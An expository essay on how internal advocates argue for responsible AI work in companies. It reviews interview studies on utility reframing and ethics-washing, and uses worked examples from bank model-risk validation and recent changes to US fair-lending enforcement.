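# Making the business case for responsible AI inside companies

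## Responsible AI work in companies and why it competes for priority

Responsible AI (RAI) is work inside an organisation to make its AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. It addresses problems such as a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, or a lending model whose refusals nobody at the bank can explain. Many technology companies have published RAI principles, hired specialists and set up review procedures.

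An advocate is anyone inside a company who argues for responsible AI (RAI) work, whether or not it is their job. Advocates seldom control the time, staff or money the work needs, so they have to get these from an audience, meaning the colleague or group whose agreement they need. The audience usually has other priorities, such as a product manager's launch date or an executive's revenue target. Advocates often respond by arguing that RAI work is good for the business.

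### What the work consists of

Much responsible AI work is routine. In a fairness test, a data scientist runs a system on records from different groups of people, such as men and women, and checks whether it makes more mistakes about one group or rejects its members more often. Explainability work tries to show which inputs led to a particular output, so that a doctor or loan officer can judge whether to rely on it. Documentation records where the data came from, what the model is for and how it performed in tests. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) identifies these three tasks as the ones researchers have studied most. Other tasks include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and pre-launch review, in which someone outside the product team checks what the team has done about the risks.

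At a very large company, this can be a lot of work. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), staff carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and the answers determine which requirements apply to it. More than 450 cases went through a programme for what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses, meaning systems that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company also has "champions" in its product groups who help colleagues apply its internal standard. This is all Microsoft's own account, and the number of reviews does not measure how many products changed as a result.

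*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who did responsible AI work of some kind. Fourteen of them worked alone, and eleven did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Many volunteers at one company could not work out how to fit this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a full-time team formed only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model already on its way to release.

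How a company was organised made a good deal of difference to these early efforts. Leaders who acted only when the press or a regulator forced them to held the work back, as did uncertainty about whose job it was and measures of success, such as clicks and customer retention, that have little to do with whether a system treats people fairly. It helped when several teams shared responsibility across the life of a product, when checks were part of the normal workflow, and when staff could take a concern to management or an internal review board. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which thirteen small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted a stronger measure than these, the power to stop a system altogether without anyone being able to overrule the decision.

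### Asking without being able to order

Few advocates have that power now. Deng and colleagues found that review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority where they exist. Most advocates need time from a product team, and someone else decides how the team spends it.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers generally found product teams agreeable, but problems arose when their recommendations would have delayed a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and resources, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. An ethics worker who wanted a team to relabel a flawed dataset might have to persuade the team to pay for it from its own project budget. Teams often asked for advice only after they had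 trained their models, when there was little time left to change anything.

So the work depended on personal relationships. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, found out who on a team had the most influence before presenting results to it. Another, Ayesha, described the etiquette of asking engineers for help: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much." Frequent reorganisations could undo this groundwork, and an intern on one such team had three bosses in three months.

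Formal roles and structures have not secured priority for responsible AI (RAI) work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many practitioners now have RAI among their formal duties, but that people who argue for it still frequently meet pushback from leadership. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares four AI organisations, describes ethics structures that lose influence under pressure to deploy.

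An advocate whose responsible AI work competes for priority has good reason to argue from premises the other side already accepts. Utility reframing does this by presenting the work as a contribution to something the audience already wants, such as revenue, quality or lower risk. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), which draws on interviews with sixteen practitioners about what had moved their companies to prioritize responsible AI, gives an example. A team at a large manufacturer wanted to collect as much data as possible, so an advocate told them that more explainable and transparent systems would get people to talk more, which would produce more data.

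The team could accept the pitch even if it didn't care about transparency for its own sake, as long as it believed that transparency would bring in data. That belief is a prediction about how people behave, and it could be wrong. The pitch also doesn't reduce how much data the team wants, which a colleague worried about privacy might well count against it.

### What 161 studies found

The best evidence on how general these findings are is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. They collected 161 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2019 to August 2025, reporting research with people who work on AI in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole group then helped sort the findings into themes. Most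 of the papers (106) used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is mostly a summary of what practitioners say happens at work. Five of the nine researchers are at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it.

Responsible AI work has improved in some ways. In the earlier studies, up to about 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and those who found a bias in a model sometimes did so by accident. From 2023 on, researchers describe dedicated posts (RAI engineers, RAI designers, ethics specialists, policy analysts) and established procedures for fairness testing. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. This comparison needs some caution because surveys from 2019 and 2024 may have reached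 different sorts of people. Vaast provides stronger evidence, having returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, mention that companies often put RAI work behind other AI development. As a result, RAI teams are short of people and have to work within timetables that product teams set. Practitioners told researchers that they ended up running surface-level tests for bias even though they knew how to run deeper ones. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch, and some employees respond to these conditions by choosing projects with better resources. The problem is worse at startups than at large companies, because startups are trying to survive and have no separate team for RAI work.

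The figure of 120 is a count of papers, not the share of companies that neglect RAI. Many of the people in these studies do RAI work or care about it, and almost any team will say it needs more staff. Still, Ali and colleagues heard about the same pressure from product deadlines in their own interviews, and the complaint has continued even after companies created dedicated roles. Wang and colleagues write that companies are rarely against RAI, but that it loses out when there are many competing interests.

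What might move it up the list? Deng and colleagues draw four potential motivators from the papers.

- **Less effort.** Teams are more likely to do RAI work if it takes less time and expertise. Researchers therefore ask for tools that explain what a fairness measure captures and when it is suitable, and that fit into the way a team already builds and tests its models.
- **Long-term profit and reputation.** RAI work can keep customers' trust, strengthen a brand and reduce later legal costs. Many practitioners named this as one of their main strategies for convincing leaders, although several researchers warn against leaning on it too heavily.
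- **Customer demand.** In some companies, work on explainability gained ground once customers visibly asked for it. The appeal here is to a sale in the near future, which is easier to point to than a return over many years.
- **Regulation.** Advocates present the work as a condition of operating in a regulated market. Laws that are still on the way can serve as well as laws in force, and the argument does best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

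The first of these lowers the cost of RAI work, whereas the other three involve a potential benefit or loss to the company. Most of the material for utility reframing comes from those three. An advocate can use several at once. The list records what practitioners and researchers think persuades companies, which is far from a test of whether it does.

The evidence comes heavily from the US and the UK. Deng and colleagues count participants from the United States in 130 of the 161 papers, but elsewhere put the American share at 38.42% and the British share at 14.21%, figures that are hard to reconcile. Only nine papers include anyone from Asia. This could affect the findings on motivators. Practitioners in continental Europe often said that they first learned about these issues through EU law, while those in the US and UK more often mentioned company policy and public debate, so an appeal to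 regulation may not be equally persuasive everywhere. Most of the studies also deal with older, predictive systems. Researchers have barely studied RAI work inside the companies at the frontier of generative AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressure to release may be different.

### Policy, practice and results

Companies can hire RAI specialists and write RAI policies and still give the work too little time. Organisational theorists call this decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results that practice is meant to produce.

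Ali and colleagues came across a clear case of the first kind. Siva, a director at a large technology company, was not an ethics worker, but almost everything he oversaw required automation. When asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, he bristled and said he had never needed to. He explained that each team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right that a small team cannot keep auditing every product a large company makes, though how many people to put on that team is also a decision about priority.

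In the second kind of gap, people carry out the policy but it makes little difference. For example, a team runs the fairness test, files the report and launches the system unchanged. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this because it is hard to measure whether a system has become fairer, so a lack of improvement is easy to miss. More formal procedures do not solve the problem. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues read, practitioners feared that their own reviews were turning into box-ticking.

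It can be hard to say whether an argument for responsible AI has succeeded. An advocate may get a sentence added to a policy but no engineer's time to carry it out, or get the time and see no change in the product. The cases of model-risk staff, data scientists, product managers, executives and AI safety staff raise three questions about the business argument. The first is whether it is true, since the promised gains, such as more data or fewer lawsuits, may not appear. The second is whether it persuades people, and whether they then do more than politely agree. The third is what it leaves out, since some harms fall on people who are not customers and cost the company nothing.

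## What persuaded companies: interviews with sixteen practitioners

Wang and colleagues interviewed practitioners about what had moved responsible AI (RAI) work forward in their companies, whereas much of the research is about what holds it back. Practitioners tend to work out tactics separately, within their own companies, and the researchers wanted to collect those tactics so that others could use them. Nearly all the interviewees described some form of utility reframing.

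### How the study worked

Between July and September 2023, Wang interviewed 16 people from 13 companies by video, for half an hour to an hour each. Participants had to have worked at a company whose algorithms raised RAI concerns, and to have had some insight into its priorities or control over them. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Half came from companies with more than 50,000 employees and four from companies with 100 or fewer. Wang asked practical questions, such as how they would pitch fairness to their CEO, or what had made a particular concern about a product seem serious enough to act on.

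Wang then went through the interviews and attached a short label, or code, to each point of interest. Datta did the same for the six richest interviews. Together they produced 967 different codes, many of them very specific. One was for the point that trade-offs come up as things like how long a team can work on a problem, never as explicit numbers for value. The researchers sorted the codes over five rounds until they agreed on six themes.

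Interviewing practitioners is a good way to find out which arguments people use, but not how often those arguments work. Because the researchers set out to learn from past successes, an argument that fails nine times out of ten could look just like one that nearly always succeeds, provided somebody remembered the success. The practitioners may also be wrong about why a colleague agreed with them, and the study does not compare their accounts with the colleagues' own. It also does not measure any effect, for example by comparing budgets before and after a pitch, or by looking at similar companies where nobody made one.

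The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their personal networks, posts on Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack, and referrals from earlier interviewees. People who answer such posts probably already care about RAI. Datta and Dickerson work for Arthur, a company in the RAI field that presumably benefits when others spend more on RAI, and Wang started the project during an internship there. The researchers disclose all this and say repeatedly that no strategy is guaranteed to work.

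*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025), a later study, gives these findings some support. It reports interviews with 22 self-described RAI advocates, who mention many of the same tactics. It has some of the same weaknesses, since it too relies on what people say about their own efforts, and 16 of the 22 worked for the same company as two of the researchers. It includes more about conversations that went badly.

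### Six kinds of motive

All sixteen participants raised the fear of bad press. Six said it helps to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and participant P15, who worked at a large electronics company, called pointing to these failures "the most effective thing". A few used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. P4, who worked in finance, saw these cases as cautionary tales that show a confident team that things can go wrong even when people think they are under control.

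But the same fear can work against RAI. P12's social media company was doing RAI work but would not talk about it publicly or adopt anything that made it visible, in case the work attracted criticism. Good press was a much weaker motivator. The notable exception was a public ethics award, which one participant's organisation then felt it had to live up to. Wang and colleagues group all of this under external cues, along with general public awareness and pressure from customers.

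Regulation, the second theme, came up almost as often, and fines mattered most. Some companies do more than the law requires. P13's financial company already followed stricter rules than those in force, in case the law changed. P4 saw a reason not to go beyond today's rules, because nobody knows what future laws will require and the extra work might conflict with them. The law can also make responsible AI work harder. If a company may not collect data on gender, its staff will struggle to measure whether a model treats women worse than men. P15 mentioned collecting pronouns instead.

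P8, from a large entertainment company, described a risk that combines the first two themes. Press coverage makes it more likely that someone will sue, and even a weak lawsuit may force the company to hand over internal documents, which could be embarrassing whoever wins.

The third theme covers the company's wider circumstances, such as its funding and the economy. P1 and P7, both at small companies, used outside grants to pay for longer projects on fairness and equity. Participants generally found more room for RAI in good years and less during hiring freezes. P4 found that connecting RAI to environmental goals executives had already committed to got the most traction at the time.

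The fourth theme, company success, contains most of the reframing and needs a longer treatment below.

The fifth theme is that a particular person, or the culture around them, sometimes explained why a company was persuaded. One CEO was inspired by attending FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. P11, an experienced advocate, described slowly winning over resistant colleagues by being thoughtful and easy to work with. Although the study is full of business arguments, P11 also found that appealing to people's morals often worked.

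Finally, companies were more likely to do RAI work that took little effort. P1 got a change made by attaching it to a hardware move that was happening anyway. P5 offered teams less compliance paperwork if they could show they were considering RAI. It also helped to present the work as quick. When P15 was trying to set up an internal review, the selling point was that it would be quicker than the equivalent process at a university. Other ways of making RAI easier to accept, such as P12's limits on how long a launch could be delayed or P5's wish to be a "steering wheel" rather than a gate, involve giving something up.

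Advocates inside a company can't cause a scandal at a competitor, a new law or an economic boom, but they can bring these events up at the right moment. This is why the themes overlap so much in practice, as the researchers point out. For example, a competitor's scandal in the news is an external cue, but it becomes an argument about the company's own success when an advocate raises it in a meeting.

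### Taking apart the data pitch

Ten participants said that RAI ultimately comes second to a useful product and financial success. P13 didn't expect companies to care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets". P6 was more sympathetic to the business side, since a company without revenue can't pay anyone to work on RAI problems. Practitioners use reframing to try to give RAI some of the urgency that revenue already has. P4 went further and attributed the supposed conflict between RAI and usefulness to "a failure of imagination", but the claim in most of the study's examples is narrower.

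The clearest is P5's pitch to the team at the manufacturer. It has three parts.

The first part is the team's goal of getting as much data as possible. The team had already stated this goal, and P5 opened by reminding them of it. The second part is what RAI had to offer, which was systems that people can understand better. The team had not asked for this, and it would presumably take some engineering time. The third part is the causal claim that connects the two. People who understand a system will "talk more", and what they say is data.

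That claim depends on several others. People have to notice and understand the explanation, which they won't if it sits on a help page nobody opens. Understanding the system has to make them more willing to talk. And the team has to be able to use what they say, which having more data doesn't guarantee.

The middle step is the doubtful one. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) describes an experiment that compares people's willingness to share personal data with a human expert, an AI system that shows how it works, and one that does not. It gives reasons to expect an effect in either direction. People share more readily when they can see a benefit, and a transparent system can show them how a particular piece of information gets them a better service. But a detailed explanation of what happens to their data may also remind them of privacy worries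 and make them share less.

Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how the company uses its customers' data. If customers would be happy with those uses, explaining them does the company little harm and may well encourage customers. If they would object, an honest explanation should make them more guarded. The pitch therefore works best for companies with the least to hide, though customers arguably need transparency most when they would object to how their data is used.

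A company could test the claim by showing the explanation to half of its users and comparing how much data each half provides. Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone did this, or say whether the team accepted P5's argument and changed its system. Even if the claim is true, a team that accepts the argument has agreed to provide explanations that bring in data, and these may not be the most accurate ones.

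Other utility reframings can also be split into something the audience wants, something RAI offers and a claim that connects them. It is often easy to find out what the audience wants, since people say what their targets are. Advocates are most likely to be wrong about the connecting claim, because it usually concerns the behaviour of someone who isn't part of the discussion, such as a customer or a regulator.

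### Competitors, later costs and company values

Companies want to stand out from their competitors. Seven participants brought up news stories about companies that had mistreated or got rid of their RAI teams, and saw them as a chance for their own companies to look better. P5's company hoped to distinguish itself from large American technology firms that had visibly retreated from RAI. P10 added that competing on generative AI takes enormous computing power, so a company with fewer resources has a better chance of keeping up with the leaders in RAI than in generative AI.

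For this to lead to more responsible AI, customers have to be able to tell which company is more responsible and buy from it. P7's company, which worked in hiring, seems to have been in that position. It wanted to sell to small companies that could not risk using biased systems, and to gain the trust of underserved communities. Without that trust, it would have no customers. P8 was sceptical about the wider market, where companies were all trying to show how responsible they were with advanced AI, but "no one agrees on what's enough", so a company could call itself responsible without doing much.

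That leaves plenty of room for ethics-washing, which means claiming or displaying ethical effort for reputation without doing the work to back it up. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies often have more reason to ethics-wash than to do the real work, and they want journalists to team up with RAI experts to tell the two apart. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also worried that justifying RAI by profit tends to produce surface-level compliance. P8 and P10 did see some good in a show of responsibility, because the company may then have to follow through, which seems more likely when someone outside is checking.

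Another argument is that RAI work now will save the company time later. P10 used the term ethical debt for this. Programmers take on technical debt when they choose a quick solution that they will have to fix later. According to *Foresight for ethical AI*, developers take on ethical debt when they presume that their AI tool is ethical and, partly for efficiency, don't address its possible consequences until harm appears.

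The comparison with technical debt has a weakness, because a company that writes bad code usually has to fix it itself. But Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, argues in the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023) that those who incur ethical debt are "rarely the people who pay for it in the end". One of Fiesler's examples is a system for predicting medical risk that developers had applied to around 200 million Americans. Outside researchers discovered that it was racially biased, and until they did, any harm from the bias would have fallen on patients.

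An advocate who talks about ethical debt therefore needs to explain how it might cost the company money, whether through a regulator, a lawsuit or a customer who cancels a contract. P8's claim is more modest and easier to defend: a reasonable adjustment now will be easier than a last-minute scramble, and can stay closer to what the company already does. Even this may not persuade a manager in a company that reorganises as often as the ones Ali and colleagues heard about, because a manager who spends the time this year may be on another team when the work saves time later.

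Some advocates appeal to what the company says about itself. P11 gave the example of a CEO who writes to staff that the company believes in rigour and quality, so an advocate can say that RAI fits those goals. P6's company added "user-centricity" when it rewrote its official values, and P6 thought this was partly why it had become possible to raise RAI at all.

This argument makes hardly any causal claim. The advocate only has to argue that a model nobody has tested for bias is not rigorous work, which is partly a matter of what "rigorous" means. It is a safer argument than P5's prediction about data, because no later result can show it to be false. It is also easier to agree with and then ignore, since a manager can endorse the principle and still schedule the fairness test for after the launch. The wording of the values matters too. The user of a hiring tool is the employer, not the applicant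 it rejects, so an argument from user-centricity may not protect the person with the most to lose.

Duran and colleagues found a variation that starts from something a team has already done. One team had thought of RAI as an addition to its work. An advocate pointed out that the team's decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already an RAI measure, because it protected privacy. This does not get the advocate anything new immediately, but it makes the next request look like a continuation of what the team already does.

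### A number and a story

Three participants, P6, P11 and P14, recommended combining a number with a story. P6 said that "a truly complete story has both the numbers element and the emotional", where the emotional element is what a user goes through. The combination might help because a sceptical colleague could dismiss a story about one person treated badly as a freak case. A figure for how often it happens addresses that objection, but may not convey why it matters.

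Participants often found the story easier to produce, and seven of them talked about the need for better measurement. Measurement is difficult partly because there is no single measure of fairness. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay a loan. A model approves 54 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, and nobody else. It has approved 90% of the people who would repay in each group, so a test of what researchers call equal opportunity finds no gap. But it has approved 54% of all applicants in the first group and 36% in the second, so a test that compares overall approval rates finds a gap of 18 percentage points.

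Both figures are correct, so an advocate has to choose between them or explain to a busy executive why there are two. Choosing well takes some expertise, and Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who want to use fairness software often do not understand how such measures differ. They also describe a study in which many practitioners ran every measure available and used the ones they picked to justify a model as fair. An opponent of further RAI work can also pick a figure that supports their position.

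The law may limit the personal data that a fairness test needs, and even a clear result may be hard to explain. P8 said that many fairness issues are highly technical and may have little to do with telling consumers whether a company is treating them fairly. The people who set priorities are often not technical, and some executives would like the result expressed in money, which is even harder. P8 also said that companies were reluctant to enter ambiguous areas where the work might create risk as well as reduce it.

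Duran and colleagues heard both praise and criticism of metrics. One advocate liked being able to show a problem shrinking over time instead of asking people to imagine how bad things would otherwise have been. Another, who wrote research proposals on inclusion or sustainability, had a boss who wanted to know how much carbon the research would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask". Others worried that focusing on metrics could make harm to people seem impersonal, which is perhaps the best reason to keep the story as well.

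If advocates learn that they need numbers, they may drift towards the problems that are easiest to measure, a risk that participants did not mention. P5 said that bias tests and privacy assessments got "lots of great traction", whereas accountability, transparency and the effects of AI on workers were murkier. P5 attributed this to how well people knew the issues. But bias testing also produces a result that fits on a slide, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for accountability.

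### Fitting the argument to the listener

Two participants discussed how much the argument needs to change from one colleague to the next. P11 had a "standard battery" of ideas to draw on, but stressed that someone in model risk and a data scientist have very different needs and goals. Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused, and some companies have staff to control it. A data scientist usually builds the model.

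P8 thought that people who care deeply about AI safety could come to care about fairness too, "but it's not through a lens of compliance". They would respond to arguments about safety and long-term benefit to people. This appeals to a moral concern, so it isn't a business argument in the ordinary sense, but it still counts as utility reframing because it starts from something the audience already wants. The same approach can therefore mean talking about revenue with one colleague and human welfare with another.

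Wang and colleagues infer that advocates have to adapt their reframing to people's roles and personal priorities, but can share techniques for each type of listener. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The inference rests mainly on two remarks, and neither describes a case in which a general argument failed and a tailored one then succeeded with the same person.

The interviews in Duran and colleagues give examples of how advocates adapt to executives. For a leader who pays most attention to customer feedback, one participant suggested finding out who normally brings that leader the feedback, holding sessions with customers on RAI topics, and having that same person present the results. Another participant used a management format that executives already knew, which rates work as "crawl", "walk" or "run", and showed them a table of 50 rows, all red and all at "crawl". When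 the executives asked to get to "walk", the advocate had a timeline and a list of the people needed.

Tailoring can also fail completely. Early in their career, a third advocate prepared a presentation for an executive and worked with managers to refine its business arguments. The advocate argued that the company should care about the issue because its customers did. The executive took this as an accusation that the technology was racist, kept returning to race, and rejected the whole premise.

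The interviews offer some support for the idea that different colleagues need different arguments, but very little evidence about what those arguments should be. Wang and colleagues do not specify what model-risk staff or data scientists want, and they left out individual participants' job titles to protect their anonymity. Recommending a particular pitch for a particular role therefore requires other evidence.

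## Model-risk staff in banks: unfairness as a weakness in the model

Bank regulators have published detailed descriptions of what model-risk staff do, so it is fairly easy to find out what these staff want. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and how much money to hold against losses. Model-risk staff include validators, who test models independently of the people who built them. Validators look for places where a model might be wrong, so an advocate who knows that a model works badly for some group of customers can give them useful information.

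### The validator's job

For fifteen years the main description of this job in the United States was SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defined model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". A model can therefore be risky because it contains a mistake, such as a bad assumption or poor data, or because the bank uses a sound model for something its developers never intended. The regulators had in mind damage such as financial loss, poor business decisions and harm to the bank's reputation.

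Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, understand the model and can get it changed. Validators need technical skill and a reason to criticise, which is easier to have when they don't belong to the team that built the model. They also need enough authority or support from senior management to ensure that somebody acts on their findings.

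A validator reviews the model's design and data, compares its outputs with what later happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. Developers have to document how the model works and where it is weak so that someone else can check the model.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a bank can't leave this to the people who use the model. Users tend to focus on what affects their own results or pay and seldom question an outcome that benefits them. They may even conclude that a model is low-risk because it seems profitable. A sales manager whose model brings in profitable customers has little reason to ask about the people it rejects.

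This arrangement helps an advocate a lot. A validator is entitled to ask a developer for an explanation, whereas the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had to coax engineers into helping them. The advocate also doesn't have to argue that models can be wrong, since that is why the department exists. This fits a remark by P11, a practitioner Wang and colleagues interviewed, that model-risk staff and data scientists have very different needs.

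### The guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but several changes make it less useful to an advocate.

Regulators now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk decisions, and they no longer include damage to reputation. Harm to customers was never on the list, but it was easier to argue that the earlier wording, "adverse consequences", covered it.

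The new guidance is also plainly voluntary. In their 2011 guidance, the regulators wrote that all banks "should ensure" that their policies were consistent with its principles. They now say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

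Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that an urgent business need may mean using it sooner, in which case the bank should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible in a real emergency, but a manager with a launch date can also claim an urgent business need to justify going ahead before validation.

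The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, saying that both are new and changing fast. The guidance covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not to a generative chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

The OCC has since tried to fill this gap for the banks it supervises. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. Following an executive order in October, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence. It includes credit decisions among the uses to examine and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, it says a basic rules-based agent that can start payments could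 be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. An advocate could make the same point about a crude tool that rejects people. But the wording is tentative, and banks do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

The rules may change again soon. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and an appendix that dealt partly with compliance.

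### From a concern to a finding

Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent payments, and an advocate hears from branch staff that the model keeps blocking money that recent immigrants send to relatives abroad. The advocate may well be right to tell the validator that this is unfair to immigrants, but the validator can't do much with that complaint until the advocate restates it as a claim about the model.

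Staff could check the training data. The bank may have trained the model before it started offering cheap foreign transfers, so only one payment in 200 in the data went abroad. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to track and analyse data that did not represent their own business, so that users would know a model's limits. The 2026 text is less specific, but testing may still include a critical look at the data's quality and relevance.

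Unrepresentative data is a warning sign, but the model might still work well, so the validator tests it on 100,000 legitimate payments, 95,000 domestic and 5,000 sent abroad. The model wrongly flags 950 of the domestic payments (1%) and 300 of the foreign ones (6%). That makes 1,250 false alarms, or 1.25% of all the payments. If the bank's limit is 1.5%, the model passes, even though it is six times as likely to flag a legitimate payment sent abroad as a domestic one.

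Validators have a professional reason to care about this, whatever they think about immigration, because the model's overall error rate depends on the mix of payments. If the new transfer service does well and foreign payments grow to 20,000 in every 100,000, the model will wrongly flag 800 domestic payments and 1,200 foreign ones. The overall error rate will then be 2%, which is over the limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

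The way the bank uses the model can also create risk. Its developers meant it to send suspicious payments to an employee for review, but a later team connected it to the system that freezes accounts. A false alarm that used to take up five minutes of an employee's time can now leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Both versions of the guidance warn that a sound model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it, and the current one advises further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use.

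The validator can now report that the model wrongly flags foreign transfers six times as often as domestic ones, that the training data contained very few foreign transfers, and that the bank is freezing accounts based on flags meant only to prompt a closer look. Banks have their own procedures for such findings, which typically assign a severity rating, a named owner and a deadline. Here the rating might be high because of the frozen accounts. The head of fraud operations might have 30 days to restore human review, and the developers six months to retrain the model.

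The deadline is probably the most valuable part. A product team can agree with an ethics recommendation and then forget about it, but a finding stays open until someone closes it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention documentation as a way of tracking "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". Exceptions matter because a senior manager may be able to accept the risk and leave the model as it is, but the manager has to document that decision.

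The finding no longer mentions immigrants and is now about a type of payment. This makes it much easier to prove, because the bank knows which payments went abroad but probably doesn't know which customers are immigrants. However, the developers might lower the average error rate by fixing errors on transfers by businesses, which would leave families no better off. An advocate who started with a concern about people needs to check afterwards what happened to those people.

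### Fair-lending law and disparate impact

Advocates in American banks have also been able to appeal to the law, at least when a model deals with credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through rules called Regulation B.

There are two main kinds of discrimination here. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group without a good enough business reason, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, suppose a lender refuses all mortgages under $100,000. If homes are cheaper in the areas where most of a city's black residents live, the rule will affect them more than other residents.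 The lender might answer that it loses money on small mortgages. The dispute would then be about whether that is true and whether a lower minimum would have worked as well.

Disparate impact fits models better than disparate treatment because a model has no motives, and its developers may not know that a variable they included disadvantages one group. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" of this kind since 1977. As long as agencies enforced it, a lender had a legal reason to test even a model that never used race.

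Such testing is difficult when the lender does not know its applicants' race. Analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and address. A simplified example has only two groups, with 40% of people who share the applicant's surname being black and 60% white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or about 67%. Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap between groups or exaggerate one.

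The federal government has now turned against disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The CFPB stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement even before it changed its rules, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The agency issued a final rule on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the effects test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

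In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act against some lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that almost any policy affects some groups more than others, and that a gap may come from differences in society that the company did not cause. It concludes that companies can reliably protect themselves only by considering race in their decisions, which it says is itself discrimination. The FTC also calls the surname method "dodgy" because investigators have to infer people's race before they can infer discrimination.

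The point about outside causes is a fair objection to comparing approval rates alone. It is weaker against findings like the one above, that the model is wrong more often about one group, because a bank can correct those errors without aiming for equal numbers of approvals.

### What is left of the compliance argument

In 2024, an advocate might have told a bank to test its credit model for racial gaps because a federal agency could otherwise penalise it. That argument depended on a prediction about regulators, which has turned out to be wrong for the CFPB and the FTC.

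The change applied to old cases as well as new ones. The FTC reviewed past decisions that rested on statistical evidence of disparate impact, and agreed to modify some of the compliance obligations of two car-dealer businesses, Napleton and Passport, and of an individual formerly associated with a third. A dealer that ran fairness checks only because of such an obligation would now have less reason to continue.

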